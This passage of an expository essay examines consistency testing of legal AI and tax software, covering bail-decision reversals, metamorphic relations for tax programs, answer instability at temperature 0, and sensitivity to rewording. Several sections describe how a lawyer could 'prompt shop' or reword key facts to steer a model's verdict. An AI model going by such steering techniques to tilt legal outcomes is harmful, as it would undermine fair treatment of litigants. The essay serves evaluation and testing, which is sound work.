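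In their main text, Fluri and colleagues describe all 78 as cases in which a worse record changed an original decision to deny bail. But by the counts in their appendix, only three suspects went from a clear refusal to a clear release on a worse record. For seven others, the model granted bail on the original record and refused it on a better one, which is the same inconsistency. In total, the model clearly preferred the defendant with the worse record for ten of 1,560 suspects, or 0.6%. At the higher temperature, it did so for two. Fluri and colleagues call this rate low, but add that in real use even one defendant who might do better by committing more crimes should be unacceptable.

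The 68 suspects with undecided answers are weaker evidence of error. Suppose the model refuses bail on the lighter record and leaves the heavier one to the judge. The refusal may well be correct, in which case the model should have refused bail on the heavier record too. Failing to do so is a fault, but the model gave no verdict on that record that could be false. The argument that at least one answer must be wrong applies fully only to the ten reversals.

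The 5% is also a share of suspects, and the model had ten chances to fail on each one. If it failed only once on each of the 78 suspects, it failed on 0.5% of the 15,600 pairs. The true share may be higher, because the model could fail on several copies of one suspect. There were fewer inconsistencies at the higher temperature, although one would expect more stray answers there. Fluri and colleagues don't explain this, and chance may account for some of the changes at either setting.

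The small number of fields in each description may explain why GPT-3.5-turbo did so much better here than at forecasting. The model can apply a simple rule to them and be mostly consistent without necessarily being right in law. A full case file would make this harder. GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations old, and there seems to be no published repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The percentages may therefore not hold for current models, whose rate of inconsistency could be lower or, on longer descriptions, higher.

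### Whether each change makes the case worse

A reversal proves an error only if no reasonable court could treat the altered record as the better one. Adding an earlier conviction seems to meet this condition, because the prompt gives only the number of convictions.

It is less clear whether juvenile charges should count against a defendant, since a charge may have ended without a finding of guilt, and a court might ignore the juvenile record of a 50-year-old. The check is still sound because it only forbids the worse record from getting the better outcome. If the juvenile charges are irrelevant, the two cases should come out the same, which the rule allows. Changing two facts at once is also fine as long as both changes favor the same outcome. If a tester added a conviction but reduced the charge, neither outcome would be a violation.

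Changing the charge is the least secure test, because a felony isn't always worse than a misdemeanour for the purposes of bail. Nobody would dispute the example Fluri and colleagues give, which replaces murder with a small theft. But a judge might reasonably release someone accused of forging a cheque, a felony in many places, and detain someone accused of a misdemeanour assault on a partner, because the partner may be in danger. If changing the charge produced such a pair, the check would raise a false alarm. Keeping the type of offence fixed and changing only the amount stolen, for example, would avoid the problem.

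The wording of the question might also cause false alarms. Courts often have more than two options, since they can release a defendant with or without requiring bail. *Triage Score* (2026), which examines a tool for pretrial decisions, notes that even a decision not to require cash bail differs from release, because another case may keep the defendant in jail. A model asked whether someone "should be released on bail" might answer NO for a trivial charge, because the person should go free without bail, and YES for a more serious one. Both answers could be correct. This reading is unlikely, because the prompt also asks the model to decide whether to grant bail, and the model's written reasoning would show if it had read the question this way. But with only ten clear reversals, even a few misreadings would matter. A new version of the experiment should have the model choose from a list of options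 ordered from most to least lenient.

### A model that refuses everyone

A model that answers NO for every defendant never gives a better outcome to the defendant with the worse record. It would pass all 15,600 comparisons and beat GPT-3.5-turbo, even though its answers don't depend on the records.

A model that releases everyone also passes, as does any model that applies a cut-off, such as releasing only people with fewer than three earlier convictions. If records listed only the number of convictions, from zero to ten, 12 different policies would pass, ranging from releasing nobody to releasing everybody. A defendant with five convictions would go free under half of them. The bail rule gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

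*Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes Escher and Banovic's test of "Do I Qualify?", an online tool that told Pennsylvania households which public benefits they could probably get. The tool found every test household ineligible for subsidised child care, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. A monotonicity check that lowered a household's income and required it not to lose eligibility would have missed this fault, because the tool found no household eligible. Escher and Banovic found the fault by writing their own program from the state's handbook and comparing its results with the tool's on households drawn from census data.

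A model can also pass a test on a single field by ignoring that field. Christakis and colleagues found no violations when they changed whether a defendant had reoffended before, but they then noticed that this field almost never affected either classifier's output. The tree's zeros for misdemeanours mean something different if the tree actually uses that field. Testers should therefore report the number of violations together with how often the model grants bail and how often each change alters the answer in the permitted direction. The model that refuses everyone would fail tests in which the law requires the answer to change.

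### Comparing similar taxpayers

Escher and Banovic could write a rival program because one state's handbook covered the benefits. US federal tax law is far longer. Its statutes fill over 2,600 pages, and regulations, rulings and clarifications bring the total to nearly 9,000. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) compared taxpayers with one another instead of working out the correct tax for each test case. Faults in such software can cost its users money, because a US tax court has held that even accidental misuse is no defence against penalties.

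They justify their method by stare decisis, arguing that similar cases must get similar rulings. This is a loose use of the doctrine, since no earlier decision is involved. Their relations come from official publications that explain the tax statutes. Tax law suits consistency checks because a provision usually specifies both which fact matters and whom it favours, whereas CATO's designers had to work this out from judges' opinions.

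Write $F(x)$ for the refund that the software computes for taxpayer $x$, with a negative number if $x$ owes money. Write $x \equiv_{L} y$ if the two taxpayers are identical except possibly in field $L$. Blind taxpayers get a larger standard deduction, so if $x$ is blind and $y$ is not,

$$x \equiv_{\text{blind}} y \implies F(x) \ge F(y).$$

Other relations require two cases to have the same result. For example, in 2020, a married couple filing jointly couldn't receive the earned income credit, which is for workers on low and moderate incomes, if their income exceeded $56,844. Such a couple's refund must therefore be the same whether or not they claim the credit.

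Working with legal and tax experts, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 relations for 2020 and adapted them to three other years. They tested OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program, for 15 minutes on each relation and averaged the results over ten runs. The 2018 and 2019 editions passed all 15 relations that applied to them. The 2020 edition failed seven, and the 2021 edition failed six. The table lists the failed relations, their thresholds for 2020, and the number of failures out of all test cases.

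| Relation | 2020 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming the earned income credit has no effect for spouses who file separately | 16,381 of 19,936 | none (the rule had changed) |
| Claiming it has no effect for a couple with income over $56,844 | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| Claiming an education credit has no effect for spouses who file separately | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
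| Claiming it has no effect for a couple with income of $180,000 or more | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
| A larger education credit never lowers the refund of a couple with income up to $160,000 | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
| Medical expenses up to 7.5% of income have no effect | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
| Itemised deductions above the standard deduction never lower a couple's refund | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

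The nine relations that OpenTaxSolver never broke cover age and blindness, children, and further points about the same credits and deductions. Two of them compare four taxpayers. For example, the education credit shrinks as a couple's income rises from $160,000 to $180,000. An additional claim must therefore be worth at least as much to a couple below that range as to a couple within it. If $x$ and $y$ are the poorer couple with the larger and the smaller claim, and $x'$ and $y'$ the richer couple with the same two claims, then

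$$F(x) - F(y) \ge F(x') - F(y').$$

The large failure counts mostly reflect missing eligibility conditions. OpenTaxSolver gave credits to people whose income or filing status made them ineligible. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up, attributes the failures to updates that did not correctly account for new legislation. The medical expenses failures may have come from a new option to itemise deductions, which apparently let users deduct expenses that were too small to qualify. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues attribute some of the smallest counts to numerical approximation when the refund was close to zero, which is a software fault but not a misreading of the law.

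In 2021, spouses who filed separately became eligible for the earned income credit, and the software passed a relation it had failed the year before. According to Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, it passed because the new law happened to match the program's error, though nobody had fixed the program. A language model's results on consistency checks could improve in the same way if the tester updated the rules to match a new law while the model still answered as before.

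A relation can also be wrong about the law, because a fact such as age can help a taxpayer under one provision and hurt under another. Under the first of the 16 relations, someone over 65 must do at least as well as an otherwise identical younger person, because older people get a larger standard deduction. For 2020, however, workers without children could claim the earned income credit only until they turned 65. A childless worker who earned too little to owe income tax would lose the credit and gain nothing from the larger deduction. Correct software would then violate the relation, and a tester would wrongly report an error.

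Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also treat 90 passes in a row from one starting taxpayer as very strong evidence that at least 95% of that taxpayer's variants would pass. If exactly 95% passed, the probability of 90 consecutive passes would be $0.95^{90}$, or about 1%. Such a run could still miss a fault that affects one variant in a hundred, and it covers only the kinds of variant that the relation generates.

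### When paying more on a higher income is not enough

A program can satisfy monotonicity and still give almost every taxpayer the wrong bill. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, have an example with a single person who pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the part between that and $47,150. On an income of $20,000, the tax is

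$$0.10 \times 11{,}600 + 0.12 \times 8{,}400 = 1{,}160 + 1{,}008 = 2{,}168$$

dollars. A faulty program that charges a flat 12% on everything gives $2,400, which is $232 too much. Under the flat tax, people with higher incomes still pay more, so the program passes.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore propose higher-order relations, which compare how fast the tax rises between different pairs of incomes. Let $T(x)$ be the tax on an income of $x$, and take a base income $x$ and two higher incomes $y_1$ and $y_2$. In simplified notation, their printed relation for the 12% bracket is

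$$\left| \frac{T(y_1) - T(x)}{y_1 - x} - \frac{T(y_2) - T(x)}{y_2 - x} \right| < 0.12.$$

Flat-rate programs pass this test, contrary to the paper's claim. Under a flat 12% tax, both fractions equal 0.12 whatever incomes the tester picks, so their difference is zero. The flat tax also passes the paper's stricter version, which requires the two fractions to be about equal. No comparison of slopes inside this bracket could expose the flat tax, because the correct tax there is $0.12x - 232$, the flat tax is $0.12x$, and the 232 cancels when the tester subtracts one tax bill from another.

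A comparison across the bracket boundary does work, and their system includes one, which they call a threshold jump test. It uses a base income below the boundary, a second at or just below it, and a third above it. The tester calculates the slope from the base to the second income, $R_1$, and from the base to the third, $R_2$. Since the higher rate applies only above the boundary, $R_2$ must be greater than $R_1$. The table applies this test to incomes of $5,000, $11,600 and $20,000.

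| Program | Tax on $5,000 | Tax on $11,600 | Tax on $20,000 | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $500 | $1,160 | $2,168 | 0.100 | 0.111 | passes |
| Flat 12% | $600 | $1,392 | $2,400 | 0.120 | 0.120 | fails |
| Highest bracket rate on the whole income | $500 | $1,160 | $2,400 | 0.100 | 0.127 | passes |

The program in the last row applies the rate of the taxpayer's highest bracket to the entire income. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues report that language models can make what appears to be the same mistake when asked to calculate tax with progressive brackets. The program passes the threshold jump test because its slope does increase, although by too much. The error shows up under a different relation. When income rises from $11,600 to $11,700, the program raises the tax by $244, from $1,160 to $1,404, but under the bracket rules an extra $100 of income never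 adds that much tax.

A tester could combine the two by requiring $R_2$ to equal 0.1112, the value that follows from the two rates. But this requires calculating part of the correct tax, which metamorphic testing was supposed to make unnecessary, and nobody could supply such a number for a question like bail.

### Tax programs written by language models

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues used these tests on tax software that language models had written. Their system, Synedrion, divides the work among several language-model agents. One turns official tax publications into structured rules, others write and review the code, and a testing agent generates groups of taxpayers for whom a relation should hold. If the code violates a relation, the reviewing agent uses the example to repair the code.

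One of their examples concerns an education credit worth 100% of the first $2,000 of expenses and 25% of the next $2,000. A faulty program lowered the tax by $1,200 when expenses rose from $1,000 to $2,000, and by another $1,200 when they rose to $3,000. These results satisfied an ordinary relation, that higher expenses never raise the tax, but failed the higher-order test because the second reduction should have been much smaller than the first.

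The researchers could also measure how often the programs were right, which a tester of bail decisions cannot do. They wrote a reference program for the 2021 tax year and used it to produce test cases with known answers. Each setup generated code ten times for each of six tasks. The hardest task covered retirement income, including its penalties and exceptions. For this task, the table gives the share of test cases that the worst of the ten programs passed.

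| Model | Single model, step-by-step prompt | Agents, no relations | Agents, ordinary relations | Agents, higher-order relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 78% | 86% | 93% |

Most of the improvement over a single model came from dividing the work among agents, before any relations were involved. Ordinary relations then added 8 to 11 percentage points, and replacing them with higher-order ones added a further 5 to 14. (In their discussion, Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues give GPT-4o's score with ordinary relations as 72%, but in their table that is its score without any, so the extra gain for GPT-4o is 5 points rather than 16.)

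These results are encouraging because they suggest that repairing violations can also make the answers more accurate, and nobody can check accuracy for bail. But they don't isolate the effect of the relations. On the hardest task, adding higher-order testing raised the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the models processed from about 111,000 to 450,000, so some of the gain may have come from the additional rounds of repair. A fair comparison would give the agents without relations the same budget for revising their code.

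The testing agent could also make mistakes. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues reviewed only a subset of its test cases by hand, and a false alarm could lead the agents to change correct code. They also acknowledge that their reference program may contain errors. Even with higher-order relations, the worst program from Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 7% of the test cases. All the models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

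## Repeating and rewording the same case

A language model given the same case twice, word for word, may find for one party the first time and for the other the second time. Before comparing a model's answers to two different cases, a tester therefore needs to know how often its decision changes when the same case is repeated.

### Twenty identical calls

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured this on 500 hard disputes. They started from decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals, which typically sit in panels of three, and kept only cases in which one judge dissented. They left out disputes governed by state law, because it differs from state to state. They then used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. The model changed the names, because the original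 opinions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. They told it to present both sides with equal strength and not to hint at who had won. The question was always which party should prevail.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model each question 20 times in exactly the same words. They set the temperature to 0, which should make a model's answers as predictable as possible, and called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party.

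| Model | Unstable questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |
| o1 (temperature fixed at 1) | 14 of 50 | 28% |

The result for o1 is not directly comparable, because its users could not lower the temperature. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme misread a significance test when they write that o1 is nonetheless 96% likely to be more stable than GPT-4o. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time, which is not the same as a 4% chance that they are equally unstable.

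Nobody outside the companies can say for certain why answers vary at temperature 0. One possible reason is that different servers round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. The models also reasoned step by step before answering, so a small difference early on could lead to a different analysis.

The instability was mostly specific to each model. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three main models, compared with the 11.5 expected if their instabilities were unrelated, and the correlations between models ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. A tester therefore can't assume that the questions found to be unstable for one model will also be unstable for another.

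A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed in how they weighed the arguments. In one dispute about commercial speech, for example, the law allowed a restriction only if it was no more extensive than necessary, and the models' answers varied from run to run on whether the restriction met this condition.

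Where the law leaves a choice like this, each answer may be defensible on its own, but two people with identical cases would still get different outcomes for arbitrary reasons. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge, James Shull, who decided a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench without needing to show that he had chosen the wrong parent.

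The most stable model was not noticeably better at predicting what the courts had done. GPT-4o agreed with the court in 53.9% of its answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 46.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give these figures a margin of error of about one percentage point and treat the differences from 50% as statistically significant. However, that margin depends on treating the 20 answers to each question as independent. A margin of about four points is more realistic with only 500 questions, and under that margin none of the three rates is clearly different from 50%.

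These rates probably overstate instability on routine questions, because the disputes had divided experienced judges and the arguments were deliberately balanced. All four models also date from 2024. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested later models in a different way. It used 15 split appeal decisions from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, and kept the facts of each dispute the same while varying the arguments. Four language models of differing skill wrote the arguments, each assigned at random to either side. The best advocate beat the worst in roughly 66% to 79% of trials when Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 was the judge, depending on the model and its settings, and in about 90% when the judge was one DeepSeek model.

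A judge who never responded to arguments would have given each advocate half the wins. Judges should respond to arguments, so a changed verdict in this experiment is not a violation. But a tester who changes a fact should keep both sides' arguments the same, because otherwise a better brief may explain the new verdict. The language of the case may matter too. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers generally vary less between runs in English than in other languages, so a test in English may overstate how consistent a model would be for a court that works in another language.

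### Telling chance from error

The number of unstable questions depends on how many times the tester asks. Suppose a model usually finds for the landlord in some dispute but finds for the tenant in 5% of calls. The probability that at least one of 20 calls favours the tenant is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

so more than a third of such questions would look perfectly stable. Even 20 identical answers are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a minority answer that appears in up to 14% of calls. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the minority answer only once or twice. A second batch of 20 calls would probably have moved some questions into the unstable group and others out of it.

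Chance also produces violations of other rules. A model that tossed a coin for each defendant would break the bail rule a quarter of the time, by refusing the one with the lighter record and releasing the other. In general, if the model releases the defendant with the lighter record with probability $r_1$ and the other with probability $r_2$, and the two calls are independent, a pair breaks the rule with probability

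$$(1 - r_1)\, r_2.$$

A model can therefore break the rule even if it is less likely to release the defendant with the longer record, as it should be. If it releases the first defendant in 90% of calls and the second, who has the longer record, in 80%, it will still break the rule in 8% of pairs by releasing only the second.

The table shows how these numbers depend on the share of calls that give the less common answer. The fourth column assumes the altered fact has no effect on the model, so every violation is due to chance.

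| Share of minority answers | Two identical calls disagree | Both answers appear in 20 calls | A pair breaks the bail rule | Majority of five calls gives the minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 18% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 64% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 32% | 99% | 16% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | 25% | 50% |

Testing many altered copies of one case makes it much more likely that the case will show a violation by chance. The bail experiment used ten copies of each suspect's case, so a model that decided by coin toss would have broken the rule for 31 of every 32 suspects.

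The tester can separate chance from systematic error by asking about each version of the case several times and comparing the majority answers. This reduces violations caused by chance and makes systematic ones show up more often. In the example with release rates of 90% and 80%, using the majority of five calls lowers the share of violations from 8% to less than 1%. If the model instead applies the rule backwards, releasing the defendant with the lighter record in 20% of calls and the one with the heavier record in 80%, single calls break the rule in 64% of pairs and majorities of five break it in 89%.

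Voting helps little when the model is close to evenly divided. If it favours one party in 55% of calls, the majority of 21 calls will still go to the other party about a third of the time. In such cases, it is better to compare the counts directly. Suppose the model releases the defendant with the lighter record in 6 of 20 calls and the one with the heavier record in 15 of 20. If the extra convictions made no difference to the model, a gap at least this large in favour of the heavier record would arise in only about one in 200 experiments. Counts of 9 and 11 could easily arise by chance.

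Fluri and colleagues ran a control of this kind, though only for forecasting questions. When they gave GPT-3.5-turbo four differently worded versions of a question, its highest and lowest probabilities were more than 20 percentage points apart for about 30% of questions, compared with 6% when they repeated the same wording four times. Chance therefore explained about a fifth of the large disagreements, and the wording seems to have caused the rest.

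Majority voting can also make a model look more consistent than it is in use. If a court's system asks the model only once, the litigant gets that one answer, even if the majority of 20 would have gone the other way. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues think it fair to count random answers as inconsistent, at least where the stakes are high. A tester should therefore report the violation rate for single calls as well as for majorities, unless the system in use also takes a vote.

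### Rewording one fact

The small classifier that Fluri and colleagues trained on human rights cases avoids this problem. It runs an early language model, legal-BERT, over each fact of a case and computes a probability that the state violated the applicant's rights. Since it doesn't generate text by random sampling, the same facts should get the same probability every time, and any change can be attributed to the rewording.

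They tested it on 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in two ways. In the first test, they picked ten facts at random from each case and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword each fact three times. They then substituted one reworded fact at a time, which gave 30 versions of each case. In the second, they reworded only the fact with the highest attention weight, which gave three new versions of each case. Attention weights are numbers inside the classifier that determine how much each fact contributes to the result.

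The random rewordings rarely changed a decision, and did so only when the original probability was close to 50%. Rewording the most heavily weighted fact changed far more decisions. It reversed 50% of the decisions in which the classifier had originally found no violation of human rights, and 7% of those in which it had found one. As with the chess engine, random sampling made the classifier look far more consistent than targeted search did, even though random sampling made ten times as many attempts per case.

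Fluri and colleagues take the imbalance between 50% and 7% as evidence of a strong bias towards finding violations. The classifier's results on labelled cases also suggest this bias. It found 93% of the violations that the Court had found, but about 19% of the violations it reported were ones the Court had not found. GPT-3.5-turbo's prose may also have contributed to the imbalance, since the classifier was trained on the Court's prose and might react oddly to a different style. Having a person write some of the rewordings would help test this.

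Random rewording estimates how often an incidental choice of words would affect the model's judgment, for example if another clerk had written the summary. Targeted rewording shows whether a damaging choice of words exists and is easy to find. Targeted rewording matters more when the parties write their own statements of fact, because a lawyer will take the most care over the most important fact and could try several versions on the same model.

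Users of a closed model can't read its attention weights, but they can search more crudely, for example by deleting each fact in turn, asking the model several times about each shortened case, and seeing which deletion most changes how often it reaches each verdict. They could then concentrate their rewordings on that fact. Cases in which repeated calls already disagree are also worth testing, since the classifier's random failures occurred where it was close to undecided.

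More recent language models are also sensitive to wording in human rights cases. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) reworded the question of whether the state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights, without changing the facts. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and between 13.8% and 23.3% of each model's verdicts changed. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each percentage comes from about 30 cases, so the range corresponds to between four and seven changed verdicts per model.

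### Nine questions about one insurance claim

*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, on insurance contracts, that tested whether chatbots' answers about the ordinary meaning of a word depend on how the question is worded. US judges often interpret a disputed word in a contract or statute as an ordinary speaker would understand it. One federal judge, Kevin Newsom, has asked chatbots for help with this, including in a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

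Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short scenarios that other researchers had written for a survey. In one, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. They asked 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 whether the insurance covered the loss, phrasing the question in nine ways. They asked for "yes or no" and for "no or yes", and they asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. In other versions, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement that he was covered, or with one that he was not. The last two versions offered the answers as options A and B, in either order.

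Testing 15 models on 138 scenarios produced 2,070 sets of nine answers. In 2,061 of them, the model found the loss covered for at least one phrasing of the question and not covered for another. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a lawyer could exploit this by "prompt shopping", or rephrasing the question until the model gives the desired answer.

The figure of 2,061 makes the models look more alike than they were. On the plain "yes or no" question, six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, so they were hardly responding to the facts. A model that always answered "yes" and always picked option A would find for the policyholder under five phrasings and against him under four, whatever the scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in some versions and "not covered" in others. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split its answers five to four on 129 of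 the 138 scenarios. Random answers would split this way only about half the time, so the model was probably following a fixed pattern of this kind.

GPT-4 did much better. It gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings for only five scenarios, but under at least eight for 68 and at least seven for 125. Many of its failures involved just one or two phrasings. Across all the models, four phrasings produced about two-thirds of the minority answers. Three of these involved disagreement or agreement with a negative statement, and the fourth was one of the versions with options. Without these four, the models were unanimous in about a third of cases, up from fewer than 1%.

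These results reflect how well models read negatives as much as how well they interpret contracts. People can also misread a question such as whether they disagree that John is not covered, and the survey participants do not seem to have answered all nine versions. The violations are still real, since the nine questions are equivalent. But a judge is much more likely to ask a plain question than one with a double negative, so the failures on the simpler phrasings matter more in practice.

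Purushothama and colleagues also made the models answer immediately, measuring the probability of "yes" and "no" as the first word. This removes most of the chance variation but prevents the models from reasoning before they answer. None of the models was a reasoning model, and several had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their results may underestimate what models can do. Repeating the study with current models that reason before they answer would be more informative about tools that a court might use today.

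They also compared the models' answers with the original survey, in which about 30 people judged each scenario. The best match came from GPT-4 on the plain "yes or no" question. With the most favourable cut-off, its probabilities predicted the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. Other phrasings gave worse matches, and for some the relationship with the survey answers was negative. A model's agreement with ordinary speakers may therefore depend on how the question is phrased.

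### When the rewording changes the case

Purushothama and colleagues wrote their nine phrasings by hand partly because earlier researchers had relied on paraphrases written by language models. Language models can easily produce thousands of paraphrases, but some will describe a slightly different case. If the model being tested changes its verdict on one of these, both verdicts may be correct.

Such false alarms are likely in legal text because words that are nearly interchangeable in conversation can have different legal effects. A paraphrasing model might replace "burgled" with "robbed", although robbery involves force or threats against a person and burglary generally does not. It might also change "the company was told of the defect" to "the company knew of the defect", settling a question the parties dispute.

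Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how common false alarms are outside law. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 with 36 rules on four language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and rating how positive a text is. About 18% of the more than 561,000 tests ended in an apparent violation. They examined 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors and 38% to be false alarms.

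The 38% is an average over very different rules. Cho and colleagues examined about three violations for each combination of model, task and rule, so a rule that produced thousands of violations counted no more than one that produced a handful. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a later paper on their testing tool, gives a range from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and task. The 38% is a good reason to measure the rate for each rule in a legal experiment, but it should not be used as an estimate of that rate.

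Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a rule meant to add a small misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and the question no longer made sense. Other false alarms came from comparing free-form answers, because the software sometimes treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers. This problem did not arise on a task with only three permitted answers, so a legal test can avoid it by requiring a verdict from a fixed list. Faulty changes to the input would still cause false alarms in such a test.

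Repeating a test doesn't reveal a faulty rewording. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests until each had run ten times. About 62% failed in at least six runs and 28% failed in all ten, which suggests that most of the violations were not due to chance. But among the violations checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a faulty input recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. If a paraphrase has turned a burglary into a robbery, a careful model should give it a different verdict from the original in every run.

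Targeted search can make the problem worse, because a tester who generates many rewordings and keeps those that change the verdict will tend to collect the ones that changed the case itself. The risk is greatest when rewording the most important fact, since a small shift in its meaning is most likely to alter the correct answer. Fluri and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the reversals in their targeted test. However, they did not report how many rewordings they rejected.

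A lawyer should compare the original case and its rewording before seeing the verdicts, and decide whether any difference could matter under the governing law. Someone who knows that the verdict changed may look harder for a difference or dismiss one too readily. Having the lawyer check a sample of the rewordings that did not change the verdict also helps. If faulty rewordings are just as common in that sample, the paraphrasing is poor in general, and in some apparent passes the model may have missed a change that should have altered its answer.

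## Whether language models can reason from precedents

To check a verdict against a precedent, someone has to read both cases, list their factors, compare the lists and decide whether any difference justifies a different outcome. A lawyer can do this for a few dozen cases but not for thousands, so a tester may want a language model to do it. A model that decides cases from precedent also needs these skills.

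### Comparing two lists of factors

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested how well models compare cases, without also testing how well they read them. They gave six models pairs of trade-secret disputes, each described by four of CATO's factors. One dispute in each pair was a precedent with a known winner. A program worked out the correct answers from fixed rules, so the models' answers, unlike verdicts, could be marked right or wrong.

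The first task was to list every distinction between the two cases, meaning every difference in factors that would free a court from following the precedent under the result model. All six models gave the right list for all 253 pairs, so each model's true error rate on such pairs is probably below about 1.2%. However, the prompt explained how to find a distinction, and a few lines of ordinary code could perform the same task.

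The second task was to judge how much one distinction matters. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it. Zhang and colleagues group factors under broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. In their example, a company with no security measures lost its suit against a former employee. A second company also had none, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. The second company's lawyer can emphasise this difference, because nothing in the first case showed that the employee had notice. If some other fact in the first case had shown it, the opposing lawyer could downplay the difference by replying that both employees had notice.

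For the third task, the models had to find all the significant distinctions in a pair, and only an exactly correct list counted.

| Model | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 30.0% | 0% |

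It is hard to say how far above chance the scores in the middle column are. The paper describes the answer as two yes-or-no values, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time, but its printed prompt calls for only one, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

Some of the drop in the last column comes from the strict marking. If a pair has four distinctions and a model judges each correctly 79% of the time, it will get all four right in about 38% of pairs, which is close to the reasoning Qwen3's 34%. But this can't explain GPT-5's score. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each distinction with 92% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about half the time. Either the distinctions in the second task were easier, or GPT-5 does worse when it has to judge several together.

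For example, gpt-oss-120b wrongly treated the fact that the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's as significant. It did not account for the invasive techniques that the defendant in the precedent used to get the information, which supported the same legal issue in a different way.

Reasoning before answering seems to help a lot, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 79% and 34% where the other version scored 30% and 0%. Zhang and colleagues report that models consistently used more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. GPT-5, for example, averaged 4,456 tokens on wrong answers in the second task and 3,081 on right ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on wrong answers in both harder tasks, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the gap in the third task was 27 tokens out of about 15,000. Even where the pattern holds, it doesn't show that longer reasoning does harm,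 because difficult pairs tend to produce both more reasoning and more errors. Giving a model the same pairs with different limits on its reasoning would be a better test.

All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better on the harder tasks. A strict a fortiori check doesn't require a language model to perform those tasks, because under the result model of precedent, any distinction, significant or not, means the precedent doesn't decide the new case.

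### Getting the factors out of a text

Real disputes don't come with a list of factors. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for signs of CATO's 26 factors in the numbers that three small open-weight models compute internally as they read. They had another language model write thousands of short passages, most illustrating a particular factor. A person checked 220 of them and agreed with the labels on 217. Zhang and Ashley then trained a simple classifier for each factor on the models' internal numbers and tested it on new passages.

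Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For every factor in every model, the best classifier scored at least 0.998. A second analysis broke the models' internal numbers into thousands of separate features. Classifiers limited to the best five features averaged about 0.99, compared with about 0.55 for five random features.

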